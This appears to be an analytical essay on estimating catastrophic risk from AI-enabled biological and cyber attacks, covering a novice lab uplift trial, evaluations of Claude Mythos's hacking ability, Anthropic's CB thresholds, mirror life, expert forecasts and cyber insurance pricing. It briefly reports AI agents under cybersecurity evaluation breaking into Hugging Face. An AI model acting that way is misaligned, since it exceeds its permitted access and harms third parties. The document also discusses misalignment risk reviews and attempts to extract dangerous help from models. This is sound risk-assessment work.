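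Society's response depends on nurses, engineers and truck drivers continuing to work. This is easy to overlook because they have done so in nearly every recent disaster, including COVID-19, when others stayed at home. If a disease killed half of the people it infected, many of these workers might reasonably stay at home too. That would slow the disease, but it would also cut off food, water and electricity, which could cause further deaths.

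Historical death tolls and losses already reflect how people responded, so tails fitted to them include the effect of that response. Lowering the estimate to account for response would count it twice, unless the response is expected to be faster or better than past ones.

A cap that depends on these conditions is most likely to fail against the worst attacks, and capable attackers can choose attacks that make it fail. In the 1,000-attack model, a cap of 1,000 deaths that failed at random in one in ten of the attacks that reached it left a 3% chance of an attack that killed 3,000 or more people. If the cap instead fails against the deadliest tenth of those attacks, which would each kill more than about 5,200 people, the chance rises to 15%, about half of what it would be with no cap.

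## Experiments and tests of new AI-enabled attacks

New kinds of attack are hard to respond to because most defenses are based on past attacks, as the rules on hijacking were before September 11. New kinds of attack are also missing from the records that analysts use to estimate the tail, so they are a separate source of risk that even a perfect analysis of past attacks would miss.

Even a rare new kind of attack can account for most of the deadliest attacks, as a small change to the 1,000-attack model shows. Suppose that, on average, one attack in 1,000 is of a new kind with a tail exponent of 0.6, about the same as for epidemics, and the rest have the usual exponent of 1.4. Every attack of either kind kills at least 10 people. The new kind then accounts for 9% of attacks with 3,000 or more deaths, but 91% of those with a million or more. A record of 1,000 attacks has a 37% chance of containing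 none of the new kind. A curve fitted to such a record, however carefully, would underestimate the chance of a million or more deaths by a factor of 11.

Experiments can test what people are able to do before anyone attempts a real attack. They usually measure uplift, which is how much better an attacker does with AI than without it. Researchers can't learn from experiments who will want to attack, and they have to use harmless stand-ins for real attacks.

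### A trial with 153 novices

OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the AI evaluation organization METR (2026). This doesn't prove that AI can help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it can, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates.

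Of the 153 participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety filters were switched off. Participants worked in a laboratory without instruction for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

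| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.76 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.03 |
| All three core tasks, estimated from a model that pools the tasks | | | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) | |
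| A typical task of this kind, from the same model | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) | |

AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, but most of the other results slightly favored AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the advantage in growing cells was statistically significant. One such result among this many comparisons is weak evidence by itself, but the general pattern suggests a modest benefit. The pooled model, which Hong and colleagues chose after seeing the results, gives an 86% probability that AI helps with a typical task.

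The trial was also less sensitive than its size suggests, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### Bad advice and better models

One explanation for the small effect is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. The trial provides some support for this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, and the AI group's confidence that the models were helping fell over the weeks. Uplift also seems much larger on tasks without hands-on work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet.

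But the models also gave a lot of bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations from the DNA task. Of the 56 people in the AI group who had requested the right materials, only 29 had used an approach that could have worked. Many had ordered several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate in the hands-on part could be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that had made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. However, nobody can know whether the others would have failed in the laboratory even with the right approach.

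If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice, and had succeeded as often as the 29 who did receive it, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spot bad advice may also be more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes, and they expect a new trial to find more uplift.

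Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that security experts rely too heavily on inexperience as a barrier to misuse, when the simplest kinds need only basic skills. The trial also gives this argument some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor.

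Automation could weaken the barrier as well. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, supplied it and fixed some of its failures, and the experiments involved only DNA and similar molecules. Turner points out that the work doesn't show that novices could use such a laboratory for anything dangerous.

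No later trial has repeated the test at this scale with newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial by the AI company Reflection in which novices wrote a plan for making a dangerous virus, with help from either Reflection's new model or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The report concludes that neither model offers material uplift, but cautions that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. The trial also compared the two models with each other, which is a poor way to measure how much either one helps. If the outlier was an unusually good plan, it matters more than the average result for the tail case.

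### What an average can hide

The risk of catastrophe depends on the most capable attackers, and an average over novices can't show the upper limit of what those attackers could do. Suppose one person in 1,000 can use AI so well that their chance of completing a difficult project rises from 5% to 95%, while everyone else stays at 5%. The average rises only to 5.09%, a change too small for a trial of this size to detect. A group of 77 has only a 7% chance of including at least one such person, but if a million people had the same models, about 1,000 of them would have the 95% chance of success.

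Even if AI raises everyone's skill equally, it can have a much larger effect on how many people can do a very hard task than on how many can do an ordinary one. If skill follows a bell curve, the difference in growing cells, 55.3% against 68.8%, is consistent with AI raising everyone's skill by 0.36 standard deviations. The same boost would more than quadruple the number of people who can do a task requiring skill four standard deviations above average, from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 7,300. This calculation takes the result for cells at face value, and the real distribution of skill may look quite different.

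The people in the trial were also unlike the attackers who worry experts most. They worked alone and had almost no training, whereas Aum Shinrikyo had a team and a virologist. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the benefit, but they could check this only for growing cells and only among participants who were all near-beginners. They warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk.

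The trial is still good evidence against the claim that AI had already made biological weapons easy by 2025, and against treating high scores on written tests as proof of practical danger. If mid-2025 models could have turned ordinary people into competent virologists, far more than 4 in 77 would have finished. Even at the top of the interval, AI would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to only about 17%. The trial was also easier than a real attack, because the organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the steps and never asked anyone to put the whole process together. However, it is weak evidence about what a trained team could do with the models of late 2026.

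### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Cyberattacks are easier to test, because a model can attack a copy of real software without hurting anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organizations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on two separate skills, finding flaws in software and exploiting them (turning a known flaw into a working attack).

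The research group combined about fifteen tests of exploitation into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). Mythos Preview also completed one simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed every time.

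This is strong evidence of a jump in ability, but only one test in the index is specifically about defense, so the index can't show which side gains more. It also doesn't measure performance against a strong opponent. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found significant progress on simulated multi-step attacks. But the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reports for the technology site DIGIT. Successful attacks on such systems would often do the most damage.

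The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. In May 2026, 21 major organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. A security company reported that even some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms, though experts had already checked the code so thoroughly that there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in finding flaws are probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better identifies which flaws matter, both of which save people time.

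### What defenders did with the flaws

Anthropic's program for defenders, Project Glasswing, has been a test of whether finding flaws makes software safer. Anthropic reported that by late May it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the difficulty had moved from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and fixing them (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June the company invited about 150 more organizations to join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

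Fixing has gone slowly. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), software maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them as of early June. Five months into the program, the security company VulnCheck found 202 confirmed fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, or 0.8% of an implied total of about 26,000 findings. Only about one finding in ten had reached a maintainer, and maintainers had fixed only about 8% of those. These counts may miss flaws that partner companies fixed in their own products, and some of the findings may not be real flaws.

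This matters for the zero-day model, in which defenders fix every flaw they find. Say software has 100 flaws, the attacker finds 50 and the defender finds 90. If the defender fixes all 90, the attacker can expect to have 5 usable flaws. If the defender fixes only 8% of them, the attacker can expect to have about 46. Defenders don't benefit until somebody installs a fix, even if AI finds every bug, as some optimists expect. As attackers get better at exploiting flaws, defenders also have less time to install fixes. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

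Tests can also lead to unplanned attacks on real systems. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic's safety rules set separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if a well-funded team working on novel weapons could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit.

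The two thresholds correspond roughly to different parts of the risk. A model that passes CB-1 mainly increases the number of people who could attempt an attack. A model that passes CB-2 could also make the worst possible attack worse, because the new weapon might be deadlier than any known one or defeat defenses designed for the known ones. (The correspondence isn't exact, since some known diseases could already cause a pandemic.)

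In September 2026, Anthropic treated its model Claude Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 as a precaution, but judged that it fell short of CB-2. Biologists who tested it gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saved experts meaningful time. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4, which would mean help comparable to a world-leading specialist's. The model had few original ideas, was overconfident, and made mistakes that only knowledgeable users tended to catch. If that is typical, AI currently helps people with some existing expertise the most, which is somewhat reassuring if ability and destructive motives rarely go together.

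In another exercise from the same assessment, five teams of biologists and skilled AI users had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary crop disease. Three teams had no plant disease specialist. The teams with specialists did slightly better on average, but the judges couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This result is less reassuring because the best team matters more than the average one in the tail case. The task was defensive, so it is unknown whether the same would hold for designing a weapon.

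Anthropic reached the same verdict on its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the assessment. Judges estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports produced with an earlier model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews such assessments closely, agrees with the verdict but doubts that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. He also complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have put a model over the threshold.

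The method has other weaknesses. In an outside review, MCNAIR notes that the decision on Mythos 5.1 rests mostly on exercises in which people try to get dangerous help from the model, and on the poor judgment the model showed in them. A small group of testers may not find the best way to use a model, which is also the problem with averages. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the definition of CB-2 now covers only models that replace scarce experts. A model might contribute to a new weapon in other ways, such as by making it cheap to try a huge number of designs.

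The risk from a model depends on its access rules as well as its ability. Anthropic released a related model, Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked, partly because American intelligence agencies believe several countries still have offensive biological or chemical programs. A government laboratory is much closer to the "well-resourced team" in the definition of CB-2 than the novices in the 2025 trial were.

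### Mirror life

Mirror life is a hazard humans have never faced. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from a right-handed sugar. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, including some who had been working toward mirror cells, urged researchers not to create one (Adamala et al., *Confronting risks of mirror life*, *Science*).

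The scientists worried that a mirror bacterium might escape immune systems and natural predators, which recognize ordinary bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules. It might then spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants with no defense against it. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. A distribution tail fitted to past epidemics is useless for estimating this risk, because no recorded epidemic involved an organism whose molecules were mirror images of those in known life.

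The likelihood of this is very uncertain. A mirror bacterium might struggle to find food, since many nutrients also come in left- and right-handed versions, and some immune defenses might still work against it. The scientists thought making one was at least a decade away and would take a large investment and major technical advances. AI could shorten that time by speeding up research. Ting Zhu, a biochemist who makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a complete mirror organism is still a long way off, and that restrictions could hold back useful research. The two positions are closer than they look, because the 2024 warning didn't object to making individual mirror molecules, some of which could become long-lasting drugs.

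Experiments can only partly test the warning about mirror organisms. Researchers can safely study how immune cells react to separate mirror molecules, but the decisive experiment would be to create a mirror organism, which is what scientists have warned against. Some scientists who had been working toward mirror cells gave up that goal, researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss what limits to set on the research, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. These steps depend on voluntary restraint, which may be enough while only a few expert laboratories could attempt the work, but would protect much less if AI made it easy.

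*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) reports a test of AI that the biologist Kevin Esvelt ran before the warning about mirror bacteria became public. He asked a dozen trained biologists to predict what would happen if someone released a mirror bacterium. Those who used a 2024 model did no better than those with only a web search. The same model reasoned correctly when someone who had helped write the warning guided it, but a smaller model failed even with that guidance. The sample was tiny and the models are now old, but few other experiments have tested whether AI can reveal an unknown danger to someone who isn't already looking for it. Nobody can repeat this one with mirror life, because newer models have probably learned about the danger from the published warning.

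## Forecasts, scenarios and insurance prices

No record or experiment gives the yearly chance that someone will use AI to start a plague or shut down the world's payment systems. Planners can instead ask experts for probabilities, estimate the cost of a hypothetical attack, or look at what insurers charge.

### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised that baseline for various assumptions about what AI could do and what safeguards were in place. The table gives the median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's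 summary of the study.

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards would make AI models harder to trick into giving dangerous help and legally require companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these measures would remove about 90% of the added risk. They were assuming the safeguards would work as intended, and nobody has measured the effect.

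The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. The median expert gave a slightly lower risk for a world in which half of all non-experts can make influenza than for one in which AI does well on a written test, even though the first sounds far more dangerous. So small differences between these figures probably mean little.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute later asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices, and they overestimated AI. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

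| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 participants | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Participants also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, accidentally or deliberately, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. After learning the trial results, 65 participants answered again, and the median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. If a future trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%.

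These answers seem inconsistent with the earlier study. Its experts had said that the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI then did so, but the next survey's estimate was still 0.3%. The two groups were different and the questions weren't identical, but conditional forecasts may poorly predict even what forecasters will think once the condition is met.

The median also doesn't show how much the participants disagreed. A quarter of the 77 participants put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. A single answer of 30% would add 0.4 percentage points to the group's average but barely change its median.

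An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is also far from the worst possible. If human-caused epidemics had the same tail exponent as natural ones, about 0.6, only 1.6% of those that killed 100,000 people would go on to kill 100 million. A yearly risk of 0.3% for the smaller event would then mean a risk of about 1 in 21,000 for the larger. The real risk could be much higher for a disease designed to kill, and neither survey's headline question covers that.

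### Why good forecasters may be wrong about rare events

Superforecasters earn their reputations mostly on questions with answers that arrive within a year or two, such as whether a government will fall. Tournaments often grade them with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event's true probability is $p$ and a forecaster says $q$, the average penalty for the error is

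$$(p-q)^2$$

A forecaster who says 60% when the true probability is 70% receives a penalty of 0.01, while one who says 0.3% when it is 3% receives about 0.0007. The second forecaster is wrong by a factor of ten, which could greatly change how much a country should spend on defense, but the penalty is only a fourteenth as large. A forecaster could therefore make tenfold errors about rare events throughout a career and still rank near the top.

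Waiting for the outcome doesn't help much either. Rejecting a yearly risk of 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level would take almost 200 years without a human-caused epidemic, and the technology would change many times before then.

A practical substitute is to test forecasters on questions that are related to the rare event but resolve soon, as the institute did with the laboratory trial. The 15 people who predicted the trial best gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, which fell to 0.10% after they saw the results. This is a slight reason to prefer the lower estimates. But whether anyone will start an epidemic also depends on how many people want to, so predicting how students will do in a laboratory is only part of forecasting the risk.

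### METR's judgment of Anthropic's models

Some expert judgments come without a number. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well.

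The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no independent tests of the models. Anthropic had the right to block publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. The review was therefore a fairly light outside check on Anthropic's argument.

The reason METR gave for its rating matters more than the rating. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the rating no longer applies once a more capable model arrives, and AI companies are working hard to build more capable models. A model that is safe because it has good aims might stay safe as it becomes more capable, if its aims stay the same.

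AI researchers may be getting help from the models they build. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November with much better access to company data, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. The more AI speeds up AI research, the sooner a judgment that risk is low because models' capabilities are limited will go out of date.

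### Imagined losses and their probabilities

In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which a cyberattack on the world's payment systems costs $3.5 trillion over five years. A 2015 Lloyd's scenario put the cost of a cyberattack that blacks out the northeastern United States at $243 billion to more than $1 trillion.

Analysts usually build such figures by assuming what breaks and for how long, estimating how much output each industry loses, and adding up the results. The total depends heavily on the assumed duration. In a world economy of $100 trillion a year, an attack that stopped a tenth of all output for four weeks would cost about $770 billion. If repairs took 18 weeks, the cost would be about $3.5 trillion. Neither calculation includes the probability of the attack.

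Johansmeyer objects that these scenarios deserve little credibility because they rely too heavily on extrapolation from scarce data on cyber catastrophes. His own list of 24 events supports this objection, since the $3.5 trillion attack would cost 48 times as much as the largest of them and about ten times as much as all of them combined. But an unprecedented event is still possible, and the same list can give a rough idea of its probability. The table uses the tail exponents from the earlier estimates of a once-a-century cyber loss. The last column multiplies $3.5 trillion by the yearly chance of a loss at least that large.

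| Assumption | Tail exponent | Yearly chance | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 events, with the exponent fitted to them | 0.5 | 1 in 75 | $47 billion |
| All 24 events, with the exponents from Henderson and colleagues | 0.70–0.85 | 1 in 400 to 1 in 1,400 | $2.5–9 billion |
| Only the seven events since 2009 | 1.0 | 1 in 10,000 | $0.35 billion |

The imagined loss is the same in every row, but the expected cost varies by a factor of more than 100. Johansmeyer is therefore right that no one can tell from the $3.5 trillion figure how much to spend on prevention, but his record can't show that the figure is absurd.

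Scenarios are more useful for practice. In 2026 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, planned to rehearse AI attacks on banks. Hinton (2026) reports in *Swiss Re* that the reinsurer Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, and the London School of Economics have also urged financial supervisors to widen their stress tests to include cyber incidents, failures of critical infrastructure and AI systems that make markets move together. A rehearsal can reveal, for example, that two banks rely on the same backup supplier, which is worth knowing whether the attack has a yearly chance of 1 in 75 or 1 in 10,000. But rehearsals can leave people prepared only for the attack the organizers thought of, just as flight crews before September 11 had trained for hijackings but not for hijackers who intended to crash the plane.

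### Why cyber insurance became cheaper

Insurers lose money when they misjudge risk, so their prices should be a more reliable guide to it than a survey. In 2026 those prices seemed to contradict the warnings. In June, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned of AI cyberattacks within months (Insurance Business, *Spy chiefs say AI cyberattacks are months away*, 2026). In October, *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) reported that warning from Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan. Yet cyber insurance rates fell by 13% in 2025 and by about another 5% in the first months of 2026 (Claims Journal, *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up*, 2026).

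Sources disagree about American prices in early 2026. The rating agency AM Best found that price cuts were steepest in late 2025 and early 2026 (Risk & Insurance, *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth*, 2026), whereas Dyson (2026) reports that prices were nearly flat in early 2026. No source reports the sharp increase that would occur if insurers expected a disaster.

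A premium has to cover the claims an insurer expects to pay, its running costs and a return for its investors. Insurers with plenty of capital may also cut prices to win customers. The loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims, helps separate the effect of claims from these other influences. In the United States it rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, according to *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026), an account of the state regulators' yearly report. Cheaper policies could produce such a rise even if attacks had not become worse. If claims had stayed the same while prices fell 13%, the ratio would have risen to 56%.

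These figures are fairly good evidence about the typical case. If ordinary losses had risen tenfold, a loss ratio of 53% would have become 530%. Dimon's warning can be right only if it concerns attacks that haven't happened yet or that insurers don't cover. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* attributes the industry's profits to faster detection with AI, strict security requirements for customers, and better recovery by customers. It also predicts a turning point soon.

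There are early signs that large companies are making fewer but more expensive insurance claims. The insurer Chubb had about 15 claims per 100 large customers in 2024 and about 10 in 2025, but the average claim doubled from $2.2 million to $4.4 million. As a result, the expected cost per customer rose by about a third.

Prices are much weaker evidence about the tail. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million a year, pays $53 million in claims and $30 million in expenses, and keeps $17 million. It also faces a 1% yearly chance of an attack that would cost it $2 billion. The expected cost of that attack is $20 million a year, so the business loses $3 million a year on average. But there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without the attack, and the insurer would report a $17 million profit in each of them.

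Prices also tend to follow losses. An AM Best analyst quoted by Reinsurance News said that the ransomware surge during the pandemic raised prices immediately, whereas this time losses are growing while prices fall. Most cyber policies last a year, so an insurer can wait for losses to rise and then charge more. This lets it raise prices in time if attacks get gradually worse, but not if a catastrophe comes without warning.

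### Limits, exclusions and catastrophe bonds

A policy's terms are more informative about the tail than its price. Almost every policy has a limit, which makes heavy-tailed losses insurable. Suppose losses start at $1 million and have a tail exponent of 0.9, the estimate by Eling and colleagues for the dollar cost of malicious attacks. The average loss is then infinite, and no premium could cover it. But the insurer's average payment per loss is $3.6 million with a limit of $10 million, and $6.8 million with a limit of $100 million. The insurer can price either policy, and the customer bears any loss above the limit.

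Policy limits don't protect an insurer if all its customers claim at once, a risk insurers call accumulation. Ten thousand customers with $10 million limits could claim $100 billion after one attack on a shared supplier, about six times the $16.4 billion in cyber premiums that Swiss Re expects insurers worldwide to collect in 2026. Three companies controlled 70% of the world's cloud computing infrastructure in 2024, and three process 97% of credit card transactions, so it is easy to imagine a common-mode failure causing such a loss.

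Exclusions are harder to interpret, because insurers exclude things for different reasons. They commonly exclude war, which could cause huge losses for many customers at once. But standard cyber policies also often exclude or limit cover for fraudulent transfers, which are an everyday crime and may fall under a separate policy. Risks that an insurer forgets to exclude can matter as much. *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reports a warning from the rating agency Moody's about "silent" cyber risk in property and liability policies. If a cyberattack sets a factory on fire, the insurer might have to pay under an ordinary fire policy whose price didn't account for cyberattacks.

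Catastrophe bonds pass part of the extreme risk to investors, who earn interest and lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The interest rate gives only a rough estimate of the disaster's probability, because it also depends on how much investors demand for taking the risk. Suppose a bond pays 10 percentage points more than a safe investment. Investors who demand twice their expected loss expect to lose an average of 5% a year, while those who demand four times expect to lose 2.5%. Insurers placed more than $1.3 billion of cyber catastrophe bonds in 2025, which would cover about 0.04% of the losses in the Lloyd's payments scenario.

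Willard (2026) reports in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* that the investment company Man Group considers existing cyber bonds well structured to withstand the turbulence around Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That is reassuring for bondholders, but an attack that fell outside the bonds' terms could still do enormous damage to everyone else.

All of this evidence covers only a small part of the problem. Insurance pays for only about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents, according to a study cited in the American regulators' report, and only 10–20% of small and medium-sized businesses buy cyber insurance.

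### Can Everest and Swiss Re both be right?

Jim Williamson, who runs the insurer Everest, said in June 2026 that cyber risk was "the same arms race" as before AI and that the media had exaggerated the Mythos story. The headline of Sclafane's *Mythos Myths* (2026) summarizes his view as defenders having the stronger position. Three months later, Swiss Re and the London School of Economics wrote that extreme cyber accumulation "by definition" exceeds what private companies can bear, and called for governments and capital markets to share the cost.

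The two statements are compatible because Williamson was talking about how easily attackers get into companies, while Swiss Re was talking about the losses if thousands of companies fail together. If defenders halved the number of successful break-ins, insurers would profit, but a failure of the largest cloud provider could still cost just as much. The views would conflict only if Williamson also meant that defenders with AI will prevent failures that hit many companies at once.

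Swiss Re's position doesn't imply that such a failure is likely, either, because insurers can refuse a risk that is too big for their capital even when they think it very improbable. At a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, the $3.5 trillion attack has an expected cost of $350 million a year, only about 2% of the premiums that insurers collect. They could add that to their customers' bills, but they couldn't pay out $3.5 trillion if the attack happened, since that is more than 200 years of premiums.

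Both companies also have a financial interest in how the risk is seen. An insurer that wants to keep growing benefits when investors believe the risk is under control, and a reinsurer benefits if taxpayers cover the worst losses and leave it the profitable risks. Cheaper ordinary policies support Williamson's confidence about everyday attacks. Confidence about extreme attacks would be better supported if insurers competed to offer very high limits against the failure of a shared supplier, with their own capital at stake.
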